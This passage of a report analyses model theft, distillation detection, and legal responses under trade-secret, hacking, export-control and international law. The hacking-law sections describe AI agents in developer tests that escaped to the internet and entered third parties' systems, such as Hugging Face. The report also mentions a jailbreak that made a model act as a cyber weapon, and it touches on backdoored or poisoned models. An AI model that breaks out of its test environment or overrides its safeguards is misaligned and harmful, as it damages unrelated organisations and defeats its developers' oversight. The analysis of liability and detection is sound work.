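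Chang and colleagues at Meta studied how to find the trace when the investigator can see only the suspect's answers. Their method calculates how training on those answers would change the weights of a small reference model. It does the same for answers that the teacher produced under the real key and under many decoy keys, then subtracts the changes that text from unrelated models also causes. If the suspect learned from the watermarked answers, the remaining change from its answers should point in the same direction as the remaining change from the real key's answers. With 999 decoys, the real key would rank first by chance once in 1,000 tests, a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

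At that rate, the method identified 79% of student models under the watermark setting that was easiest to detect and 45% under the hardest. The best earlier method identified 29% and 1.3%. The experiment covered 1,200 students taught mathematical reasoning by a single teacher model. Compressing the students or training them further by reinforcement learning did not remove the trace. Further training on unwatermarked text made it harder to detect in their answers, although it remained in the weights. A company that suspects a watermark could therefore hide the evidence from outsiders by continuing to train the model, as most developers do anyway.

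### How much a match proves

A p-value gives the chance of a false alarm for one kind of innocent model. To judge a specific suspect, an investigator also has to estimate how plausible the accusation was before the test and consider what other innocent explanations exist.

Suppose a developer has 50 rare prompts to which its model gives distinctive answers, and a suspect model gives the same answer to 8 of them. A copy that somebody has since fine-tuned would match on 30% of the prompts, and an unrelated model on 2%. If the prompts are independent of one another, the probability of k matches in n prompts is proportional to qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where q is the match rate. The evidence therefore favours copying by a factor of

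LR = (0.30 / 0.02)⁸ × (0.70 / 0.98)⁴² ≈ 1,870

This factor is the likelihood ratio. It multiplies the odds that the investigator would have given before the test:

odds after = odds before × LR

A prior probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 1,870 gives odds of about 208 to 1, or a probability of about 99.5%.

The developer's model has been public for a year, however, and its answers are all over the internet. An innocent model that learned from this text might match on 10% of the prompts. The calculation becomes

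LR = (0.30 / 0.10)⁸ × (0.70 / 0.90)⁴² ≈ 0.17

and the same prior of 10% falls to about 2%. The 8 matches now count in the suspect's favour. A copy should have produced about 15, and an innocent model of this kind about 5.

The two calculations differ only in their assumption about innocent models. Even if only 1 in 100 innocent models would match at 10% and the rest at 2%, the ratio drops from 1,870 to about 17, and the probability of copying drops from 99.5% to about 65%. An investigator who measures the baseline on a few old models, trained before the developer's answers spread online, will underestimate the match rate and be very confident in the wrong result.

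Real tests have run into this problem. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than an original and its true derivative. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a watermark designed for stolen models, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. Students of an unwatermarked teacher slightly exceeded that rate, and the paper recommends including such students in the baseline. In *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) build the comparison into their test by training two sets of "shadow" models, one on the teacher's reasoning and the other only on reference answers. They detected every distilled suspect at a significance level of 2%, but the study was preliminary and used one small teacher model.

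Even well-chosen shadow models may not closely resemble the suspect model. The best baseline would be other models from the same developer that nobody claims were copied, but outsiders can rarely get them.

### Related, unauthorised, sponsored by a state

Public accusations often combine three findings that each need different evidence: that two models are related, that the copying was unauthorised, and that a state was behind it.

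The tests described so far can show that two models are related, but not whether any copying was authorised. Cursor's Composer 2 would presumably have tested positive against Kimi K2.5, and Moonshot says Cursor's use of Kimi was authorised. To show that copying was unauthorised, an accuser needs licences, contracts, account records or signs of a break-in. Permission can also come with conditions. Kuditipudi and colleagues cite Meta's licence for Llama 3, which requires products to acknowledge that they contain the model, so a company that is allowed to use Llama 3 can still break the licence by hiding that it does.

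A model's weights don't show who ordered or paid for the copying. Evidence of state involvement comes from communications, money, personnel and intelligence, and international law has its own test for when a company's act counts as the state's. The US advisory on distillation touches on all three findings. Request logs bear most directly on how the Chinese companies got the answers, because they can show shared accounts and disguised origins. The claim that the Chinese government likely knew is an intelligence judgement, and even if it is correct, the government did not necessarily order the copying.

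Combining the findings into one accusation hides how quickly confidence falls with each added claim. Suppose an analyst is 95% sure that two models are related, 80% sure that, if they are related, one was copied without authorisation, and 60% sure that, if it was, a state ordered the copying. The probability that the whole accusation is true is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60, or about 46%.

### Showing the proof without giving it away

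An accuser who publishes its evidence may not be able to use it again. Once a secret prompt is public, the suspect can block it or train the model to answer differently. A published watermark key lets others remove the watermark, or forge it to frame an innocent developer. The test that relies on training order requires the training data, which developers may not want to disclose because of copyright claims and competitors. If the original model is closed, anyone repeating a comparison of weights needs the files that the owner is trying to protect.

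A developer can limit what it reveals. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest running their test only on data the developer is willing to show, such as the order in which its model was trained on Wikipedia articles. The test by Zhu and colleagues produces a separate result for each block of layers, so an auditor might need only one block of the original model. A developer with hundreds of secret prompts can disclose some and keep the others. It can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full list before testing the suspect model, so it can later prove it did not choose the prompts to fit the result. Each of these measures still requires somebody to trust the developer or an auditor about what stays hidden.

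Governments face a harder version of this problem, because a state may know that a rival holds a stolen model through an informant in the laboratory or access to the rival's network. Publishing the details could endanger the informant or lead the rival to close the security gap. In December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for breaking into the computers of Sony Pictures, but said it could not share all its evidence because it had to protect sensitive sources and methods. Several independent security specialists doubted the conclusion. The following month the FBI's director disclosed that the hackers had sometimes failed to hide their internet addresses, and press reports said that US intelligence had been inside North Korean networks for years. The extra evidence made the accusation more credible, but North Korea also learned something from it about how the Americans knew.

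A government can share more with the victim than with the public. The consultation by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance among priorities for AI security, and their agenda includes giving AI companies classified intelligence. This would help a company find an intruder, but it would do little to convince a third country, which would have to accept the word of a company and a government that are both parties to the dispute. A country that wants to stay out of the dispute can say that it has not seen the proof.

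### Verifying declarations between states

States could try to avoid such disputes by declaring which models they hold and where. Researchers have mostly studied how to verify agreements on AI development and use, with methods that start from computing hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates locating hardware from checking what known hardware is doing. The same division works for model weights, with some changes.

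A declaration could list each model, the sites that hold it and a cryptographic fingerprint of its files. Inspectors could then check the declared sites. Attestation hardware can report which files a machine has loaded, and replaying a random sample of logged answers can show whether they came from the declared model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also proposes security cameras in data centres, to help prevent anyone from removing chips or tampering with the monitoring equipment. None of this would require a state to hand its weights to a foreign inspector, provided that both sides trusted the machine that did the replaying.

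Changing a single weight changes a model's file fingerprint, so a slightly altered copy of a stolen model would appear on the list as a new one. Inspectors would also need a test of whether one model was derived from another, and someone would have to run it on the weights of both states' models.

Finding undeclared sites is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists several ways to do it, including satellite and aerial images (some of them infrared), on-site inspections and information from suppliers. Data centres need many specialised components besides AI chips, so a hidden one leaves a trail of purchases. But centres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden and have strong security would be hard to find with these methods. According to the paper, whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip are likely to be useful even if a state splits its AI development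 among fairly small sites.

### Why the absence of a secret copy is hard to prove

Unlike a data centre, a copy of a model's weights on a portable drive in a safe gives off no heat and uses no electricity. Running the model on a small scale also takes little equipment. A one-terabyte model needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which fit into two ordinary AI servers. Infrared satellite images would not reveal these servers in an office building.

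An inspection that finds nothing provides some reassurance, depending on how likely it was to find a copy. If inspectors would find an existing copy with probability d, each independent inspection that finds nothing multiplies the odds that there is a copy by 1 − d. Suppose a government puts the chance of a secret copy at 20%. An inspection with a 50% chance of finding it would lower that estimate to about 11%. An inspection with a 5% chance, which may be too high for a drive in a safe, would lower it only to about 19%.

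Nuclear inspectors can compare how much enriched uranium a plant could have produced with how much the state declares, and ask about any difference. Inspectors could not check for copies of an AI model this way, because copying a model uses up nothing they could count. Even if a state let inspectors watch it erase its only copy of a stolen model, it could not show them that nobody had copied the files earlier.

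States can more realistically verify large-scale use. Serving a leading model to millions of people, or training its successor, takes a great many chips and therefore large sites that inspectors have some chance of finding. An agreement limited to such uses would leave secret copies in existence, and it would do little for a state worried mainly about the copy being used for intelligence work or on a few weapons.

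## National law: trade secrets, computer crime and export control

A source host that has traced a stolen model to a particular person or company can sue, or ask prosecutors to bring charges, under trade-secret laws that predate today's AI. An organisation hacked by an AI agent is in a weaker position, because hacking laws generally apply only to people who meant to gain access. Export control lets the state restrict a transfer even when both hosts agree to it.

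### Theft of trade secrets

The main American statute, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, created two federal crimes. Economic espionage is the theft of a trade secret by someone who intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, its agent, or an organisation it controls. The benefit need not be economic. The commercial crime, theft of trade secrets, requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and either an intent to injure the owner or knowledge that the theft will do so. An individual faces up to 15 years in prison for economic espionage and up to 10 for theft of trade secrets.

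For either crime, prosecutors must also prove that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant knowingly took it without permission. Copying, downloading and transmitting all count as taking, even if the owner still has the original weights. Buying or receiving a secret is also a crime if the recipient knows it was stolen, so the receiving host could be prosecuted as well as the thief.

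The same theft can be both economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of each. If a thief sells model weights to a private foreign laboratory, prosecutors can charge economic espionage only if they can show that a foreign government controls the laboratory or that the thief knew a foreign government would benefit.

The act applies abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if any step furthering the crime took place in the United States. In 2011 an employee of AMSC, an American supplier of wind turbine software, downloaded the company's code from a computer in Wisconsin to one in Austria for Sinovel, a Chinese turbine maker. A Wisconsin jury convicted Sinovel in 2018, and the company agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million. An intruder who copies weights from an American data centre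 to a foreign server would meet the same territorial test. But a foreign company with no business in the United States has less reason to answer an American court than Sinovel, which had turbines running in Massachusetts.

Information is a trade secret only if it has economic value because others don't know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The owner must also have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. This requirement gives companies a reason to protect their secrets, and employees can tell from the measures what they may not take. Courts usually look for confidentiality agreements, restricted access and passwords, but do not demand perfect security. A developer would not need to reach RAND's SL5, and probably not even SL3, for its weights to qualify as a trade secret.

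A careless developer can still lose its case. If anyone on staff could open the weights, or managers ignored repeated warnings, a defendant can argue that the company never treated the model as secret. A developer that publishes its weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, has no trade secret in them, although its training methods may still qualify. A leak can also end protection once the files circulate widely. The leaker remains liable, but people who later download the files without reason to suspect theft probably are not.

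Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has allowed owners to sue in federal court without waiting for prosecutors, normally within three years of discovering the theft. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Chicago held that Motorola Solutions could claim profits that Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, had earned around the world with stolen code, because Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows. Collecting such an award is harder when the defendant has no American assets. An American judge also has no practical way to delete stolen model weights from a server in a country whose courts will not cooperate.

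### Distillation under the same laws

Trade-secret law applies less well to distillation than to the theft of weights. The supplier sends its model's answers to customers, so a single answer is hardly a secret, and under the statute reverse engineering is a lawful way to learn a trade secret. The supplier can reply that the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring one. That would cover false accounts and disguised locations, but not a purchase under the buyer's own name.

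The supplier would also have to identify the secret. In 2020 a federal appeals court in Atlanta held that taking a large part of a database could be trade-secret theft even though each entry was public. The database belonged to Compulife, an American software company, and the public could look up individual insurance quotes in it online. A hacker working for competitors had used a program to collect more than 43 million of them. Anthropic could similarly argue that the 16 million exchanges it complains of reveal something that no single answer does. The comparison is imperfect, because Compulife's database existed before anybody queried it, whereas a model composes its answers on request. The model reasoning that OpenAI kept from customers fits the statute better.

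A breach of contract is easier to prove. Leading developers' terms forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. But the terms bind only those who accepted them, and a laboratory that bought the answers from an intermediary may never have accepted them. The distiller may also argue that copyright law overrides the contract. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed contract claims by the social media company X against a firm that had copied public posts, partly because X was using its terms to create a sort of private copyright in other people's writing.

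Copyright gives the supplier little help. The federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in 2025 that American copyright law requires a human author, so text that a model writes on its own probably has no copyright owner. OpenAI's terms also assign any rights in the answers to the customer. It is unsettled whether copyright can protect weights, since an algorithm calculated them. Even if it can, a distiller does not copy the weights.

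The US government can also punish distillers without going to court. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions, which can freeze a foreign company's American property and forbid Americans to do business with it. Under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 2023, the president must impose sanctions on foreigners he identifies as responsible for significant thefts of trade secrets. To use that act against distillers, the government would have to treat distillation as trade-secret theft. Broader emergency powers do not require this, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Congress has barred the use of these powers to control "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

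The Commerce Department has a narrower tool, the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, under its earlier name Zhipu, and US agencies still named it as a distiller in September 2026. A listing makes it harder for a company to buy advanced chips, but does not clearly stop it from buying an AI model's answers, because the government has not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export.

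### Hacking law and the question of intent

An organisation whose computers an agent has entered would turn first to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking statute. It is primarily a criminal law, but victims can also sue. The federal appeals judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, sets out what a victim must prove under the provision on obtaining information. The defendant must have

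- intentionally accessed a computer,
- without authorisation or beyond what was authorised,
- and thereby obtained information
- from a protected computer, which in practice means almost any computer on the internet,
- with losses of at least $5,000 in a year.

The cost of investigating an intrusion counts towards the loss, so a company such as Hugging Face should easily reach $5,000. It would have far more difficulty proving that OpenAI acted "intentionally", because OpenAI meant its test to stay inside the company and nobody there chose Hugging Face as a target.

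*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) suggests using a provision that covers reckless damage. It argues that a company could be disregarding a known risk if it disables a capable model's safeguards, tells it to exploit vulnerabilities and leaves it a route to the internet. But the provision still requires the access that led to the damage to be intentional. "Damage" means harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, so copying files without changing them may not qualify.

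Cohen and colleagues rely on two earlier cases. In 1988 Robert Morris released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and disrupted much of the early internet. A court upheld his conviction in 1991, although the program had spread without further instructions from him. In 2021 a court allowed a civil claim that Porsche had violated the act with a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car. These cases show that a defendant need not have wanted the harm. But Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche sent its update to the cars on purpose. Neither decision covers a company that tried, however badly, to keep its software away from outside computers.

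The August 2026 ruling on Amazon and Perplexity clarified who "accesses" a computer when an agent is involved. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents off the site, and objected that Comet did not identify itself when the assistant was active. In March, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, but the appeals court overturned the order.

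Smith reasoned that the act punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person or an organisation. He treated the assistant as a tool that the customer uses to enter Amazon's site. Perplexity's own servers never communicated with Amazon's. Smith also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and noted that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals. He confined the ruling to the facts before the court, leaving open whether a company with more control over its agent would itself be gaining access, and whether Amazon could win under other areas of law.

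This ruling would give OpenAI limited help. No outside customer directed the agents that entered Hugging Face. OpenAI set the task and ran the models, whose commands went to the victim's servers through relays that the agents had taken over. If an agent is a tool, only OpenAI could be the person using it. The victim would still have to prove intent.

An older case that Smith discusses could be useful against distillation. Power Ventures, which combined users' contacts from several social networks, kept generating messages on Facebook after Facebook demanded by letter that it stop, and the same appeals court held it liable. An AI supplier could similarly withdraw a suspected distiller's permission in writing. If the distiller then opened accounts under false names, the supplier could plausibly claim that the distiller was intentionally entering its systems without authorisation.

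The Australian offence that best fits the Medicare breach similarly requires that a person intend to access restricted data and know that the access is unauthorised. But prosecutors can prove a company's intention by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. The taskforce examining the breach could therefore consider how OpenAI ran its tests, as well as what individual employees knew and intended.

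Intent is easier to prove when somebody hides harmful behaviour in a product. The CFAA separately makes it a crime to intentionally cause damage by knowingly sending code, which could cover a supplier that plants a destructive backdoor in a model. A customer that merely discovers an undisclosed model in its software would have to rely on consumer or contract law and show that the seller misled it or broke a promise.

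### Liability when nobody ordered the intrusion

The case for making developers pay begins with their control over the risk. The developer chooses the task and the tools, decides which safeguards to switch off, and builds the barrier around the test, while the victim has no part in these decisions. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026), Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developer to a tiger owner who fails to lock the cage. The traditional rule is stricter than his comparison suggests. Someone who keeps a wild animal generally has to pay for the harm it does even if the cage was locked, because keeping it is dangerous in itself. A court would have to extend that rule to apply it to software.

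Others object that punishment requires a guilty mind, and that nobody at these companies decided to break in. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes this as one reason for a general consensus that CFAA violations are unlikely, and adds that the intrusions did little damage compared with Morris's program. Heavy penalties might also lead developers to run fewer of these tests, which are meant to show how dangerous their models are, or to avoid searching their records for old incidents. Cohen and colleagues report that two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered during tests had not noticed until the company reviewed its transcripts.

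This objection is stronger against criminal charges than against negligence claims. Negligence does not require intent, and a developer that took sensible precautions would have a defence. OpenAI's precautions look weak in hindsight, because its agents got onto the internet days before they entered Hugging Face and the company did not stop them in time. A victim would still have to prove that better precautions would have prevented the intrusion. American courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, the kind most intrusions cause.

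Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that the victim was partly at fault, and the victim still needs a valid claim. New European Union product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly include software. They compensate only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use them.

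The executive branch has sent mixed signals on prosecution. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to enter or damage computers illegally. The order also covers wire fraud and fraud with stolen identities or credentials, according to Mondaq's *AI Authentication Management*. But the Los Angeles Times reported that FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models to commit crimes. That would exclude the developers whose tests went wrong.

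*Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) observes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to legislate. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". In December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still identified essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

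Existing law may become harsher on developers without being amended. In early July 2026 a company could claim that it did not expect a model to break out of a test and attack an unrelated third party, but that claim would not be available to a company that repeated the same set-up a year later. Repeating it would be much stronger evidence of negligence, and if an intrusion was practically certain to follow, a prosecutor might argue that the company intended it.

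### What export control covers

Export control laws require a licence before certain goods, software or technology leave a country. Many states base their control lists on those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that agrees which military and dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) its members should control. SIPRI explains that a trained model can count as either software or technology. The munitions list has a separate entry for each, ML21 for software and ML22 for technology, while the dual-use list includes both under the particular kinds of equipment they relate to.

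Unless a control list names it, software needs a licence only if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a controlled item. Technology needs one only if it is "required" for the item to reach its controlled performance or functions. Suppose a company trains a model to guide a controlled missile towards ships in radar images. The finished model is specially designed for the missile. The basic learning algorithm is not "required", because it could also train a model to sort holiday photographs. The labelled radar images are harder to classify. SIPRI suggests looking at how much the choices behind such data reflect the finished model's purpose.

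A general-purpose language model will often fail both tests, even if an army uses it every day. The rules also generally exempt software and information in the public domain, which helps people who share open-weight models. Catch-all controls cover some unlisted items according to their destination. They normally apply to items for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and their delivery systems, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. No such embargo covers China or Russia, so a state that wants to keep general models from those countries' armed forces needs broader national rules, such as those the United States has.

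A model usually leaves the country as encrypted network traffic that looks like any other, so customs officers cannot inspect it as they would a physical shipment. SIPRI notes that authorities therefore have to rely on specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. These methods depend heavily on exporters keeping good records of who could access their files. A company that does not realise its model needs a licence is unlikely to keep such records for the licensing authority.

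### The American control on model weights

In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the US control list. The entry was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which was better known for its limits on chip exports. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and exempted published weights. A common rule of thumb for the calculations needed to train a model is

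C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens, if the model uses all its weights for every token. A model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion training tokens would need about 1.02 × 10²⁶ calculations, and so would fall just above the threshold. The files themselves do not record how much computing power went into them, so an inspector would need the developer's records. A student model could stay below the threshold even if it had acquired valuable abilities from a teacher far above it.

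On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported that the Commerce Department thought the requirements would have stifled innovation and burdened companies. Chipmakers and foreign governments had objected mainly to the rule's division of more than 100 countries into tiers. The rescission also removed the control on model weights before it had any practical effect.

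### The directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, or releasing them to any foreign national. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

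The dispute began with a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown how to make Fable work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

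Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without a public rule. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown says these grounds had never before been used for a licence requirement that covers all foreigners worldwide.

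The letter also treated access to a model as an export, although the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. Under the "deemed export" doctrine, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But the Harvard Law Review doubts that answering a prompt releases the technology behind the answer. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that potential access is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. Three of its advisory opinions, from 2009 to 2014, had also treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access within the law, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

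Commerce could reply that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to a transfer. The Harvard Law Review counters with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. The analogy is good but not conclusive, because the government alleges that distillation already happens on an industrial scale. Rozenshtein suggests that some individual answers might be controlled technology, for example if they contain information necessary to develop a controlled cyber weapon. That could justify requiring a licence for those answers, but it is a weaker basis for switching off a whole model.

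On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the company had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the outcome to two weeks of close work with the company, according to Gokkoyun's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

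No court ruled on whether the directive was lawful. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but withdrew its claims after the Commerce Department lifted the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The department could therefore issue a similar directive to another company, which would have to obey or risk penalties while it challenged the order in court.

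Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that allied governments and businesses lost access to the models without warning. They argue that countries without leading AI developers should negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve. An ally running its own copy of a model would not have lost it in June, so allies have a motive to seek the weights, openly or covertly.

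### Who counts as the exporter

American regulations define the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to decide to send an item abroad. This definition does not fit theft. A foreign hacker who copies weights from a server in Virginia is not in the United States and has no authority over them, while the developer has the authority but did not send anything. Prosecutors could still accuse the hacker of an unlicensed export, because the prohibitions are not limited to people who meet the definition, but hacking and trade-secret charges would probably be easier to prove.

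An employee who secretly sends controlled weights to a foreign rival is responsible for the export. If the employee was doing ordinary work, such as copying the files to a branch office abroad, the company is normally the exporter. It can owe a civil penalty even if nobody realised that a licence was needed, because these penalties do not require intent. A developer could be liable on the same basis if its AI agent copied controlled weights to a foreign server without instructions. The developer could argue against the export penalty that it had not "sent" anything, but it would have a better defence against a hacking charge.

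When a developer puts its model on a foreign cloud, US guidance generally treats the developer, not the cloud company, as the exporter. Under the regulations, sending or storing unclassified software is not an export if the software stays encrypted end to end and the sender does not deliberately store it in Russia or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A developer can therefore keep an encrypted backup of its weights in Ireland without exporting them. Running the model there requires the machine to decrypt the weights, so the exemption probably no longer applies. Whether it applies is harder to decide with confidential computing, which keeps the decrypted weights from the machine's administrators. Knowingly giving a foreigner the decryption key needs the same licence as giving them the software.

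For electronic transfers, the EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 defines the exporter as whoever decides to transmit the software or technology out of the Union, or to make it available to people outside. A developer whose weights are stolen has made no such decision. National authorities issue the licences, and SIPRI notes that states differ in how strictly they interpret terms such as "specially designed".

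The EU has no general equivalent of the deemed export. A company in Paris normally needs no export licence to show a controlled model to a Chinese engineer who lives and works there, although it would need one to email the weights to the same engineer in Shanghai. If a customer in Shanghai sends prompts to a model in Paris and receives only its answers, the company has probably not exported the model, even though the phrase "make available" might seem to cover online access.

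## International law: sovereignty, attribution and lawful responses

International law mainly governs relations between states, so the theft of a model or an intrusion by an AI agent raises an issue under it only if a state carried out the act or failed to stop it. The legal questions are then whether the operation broke a rule, whether that rule requires intent, whose act it was, and how the injured state may lawfully respond.

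Most of the relevant rules are customary, meaning they arise from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. Lawyers usually look for them in two texts. The Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, set out when an act counts as a state's and what follows from a breach. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which a group of experts wrote for a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, applies existing law to cyber operations. Neither is a treaty, and states disagree with parts of both.

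### Sovereignty

Under Rule 4 of the Tallinn Manual, a state must not conduct cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. An operation can do this by infringing the other state's territorial integrity or by interfering with its governmental functions. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, explains how the two grounds work. (He also edited the manual.)

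Whether a cyber operation violates a state's territorial integrity depends on its effects inside that state, and the rule protects private computers as well as government ones. Physical damage is a violation unless it is trivial. The prevailing view is that causing a permanent loss of function or forcing the owner to replace parts is also a violation. Schmitt cites the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which affected 35,000 computers and required new hard drives. There is no consensus on whether lesser effects violate the rule.

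Interference with governmental functions need not cause damage. It concerns activities that only a state has the authority to perform, such as collecting taxes, running elections and enforcing the law. If a police force sends an agent into a server abroad to collect evidence without the other state's consent, it usurps that state's law enforcement, even if the agent breaks nothing. Disabling a model that a tax office uses to assess returns would also qualify, but copying it while it keeps working probably would not.

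Governments increasingly describe AI infrastructure as vital to the nation. Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024. *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026), by the international lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem on the blog EJIL: Talk!, suggests that such designations may affect how obligations based on sovereignty apply. A designation could help a state argue that an attack on the data centre disrupted public services, but it would hardly be enough on its own to make running a private company's chatbot a governmental function.

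Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. In 2018 the attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said he could not derive any specific prohibition beyond the ban on intervention from the general principle of sovereignty. A British legal adviser would therefore not apply Rule 4. Schmitt considers Britain's position the weaker one. When NATO recognised the rule in its 2020 cyber doctrine, Britain entered a reservation.

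Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, compares these positions and applies them to stolen model weights:

| Position | Who holds it | Does secretly copying weights from a company's servers violate sovereignty? |
|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access is a violation | The African Union and France | Yes |
| Only certain harmful effects count | Japan and most Western states | Probably not, if the servers keep working |
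| Sovereignty is not yet a separate rule in cyberspace | Britain | No |
| No clear commitment | The United States | Unclear |

Some states don't fit neatly into the table. Ireland includes "interference with data" among the effects that may violate sovereignty, which would cover altered weights more clearly than copied ones. New Zealand accepts the rule but thinks its precise limits depend on further state practice. China often invokes sovereignty in cyberspace, but the British research institute Chatham House found it unclear whether China regards activity below the level of prohibited intervention as a violation.

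Kurosaki argues that the United States and Britain now treat their AI models as strategic assets but hold legal positions that leave those assets unprotected, which is the paradox in his title. Those positions preserve the two states' own freedom to enter foreign networks. Kurosaki thinks customary law appears to be moving towards the view that any unauthorised access violates sovereignty. The 55-member African Union has adopted this view, and Austria extended it to industrial espionage in 2024.

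The direction is less certain than he suggests. He acknowledges that a majority of states cannot create customary law simply by voting for it. He also cites the International Court of Justice (ICJ) as saying that a state does not weaken a rule by breaking it and denying the act. By the same reasoning, Britain's open claim that the rule does not exist counts against the rule.

Kurosaki's argument is stronger for poisoned training data. The owner of a backdoored model may be unable to show any loss of function for months or years. A rule that depends on harmful effects gives the owner little protection during that time.

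### Coercive intervention

States agree much more widely that international law forbids intervention in another state's affairs, including by cyber means. Under the ICJ's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, an operation counts as prohibited intervention only if it concerns a matter that the target state is free to decide for itself, such as its economic system or foreign policy, and uses coercion.

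The Dutch government describes coercion as compelling a state to take an action, or refrain from one, when it would not otherwise do so voluntarily. Schmitt adds that the operation must go beyond influence and effectively remove an option, so that a reasonable state in the same position would no longer consider that option viable. By this standard, changing the vote count in an election is coercive, but spreading false stories beforehand may not be.

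Stealing model weights takes a valuable asset from a country without forcing its government to decide anything, but the thief could later use the weights for coercion. For example, a state might threaten to publish a stolen cyberweapons model unless the victim lifts its controls on chip exports. Because export policy is a matter for the victim to decide, the threat could be an unlawful intervention if it left the victim no realistic choice.

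### Espionage

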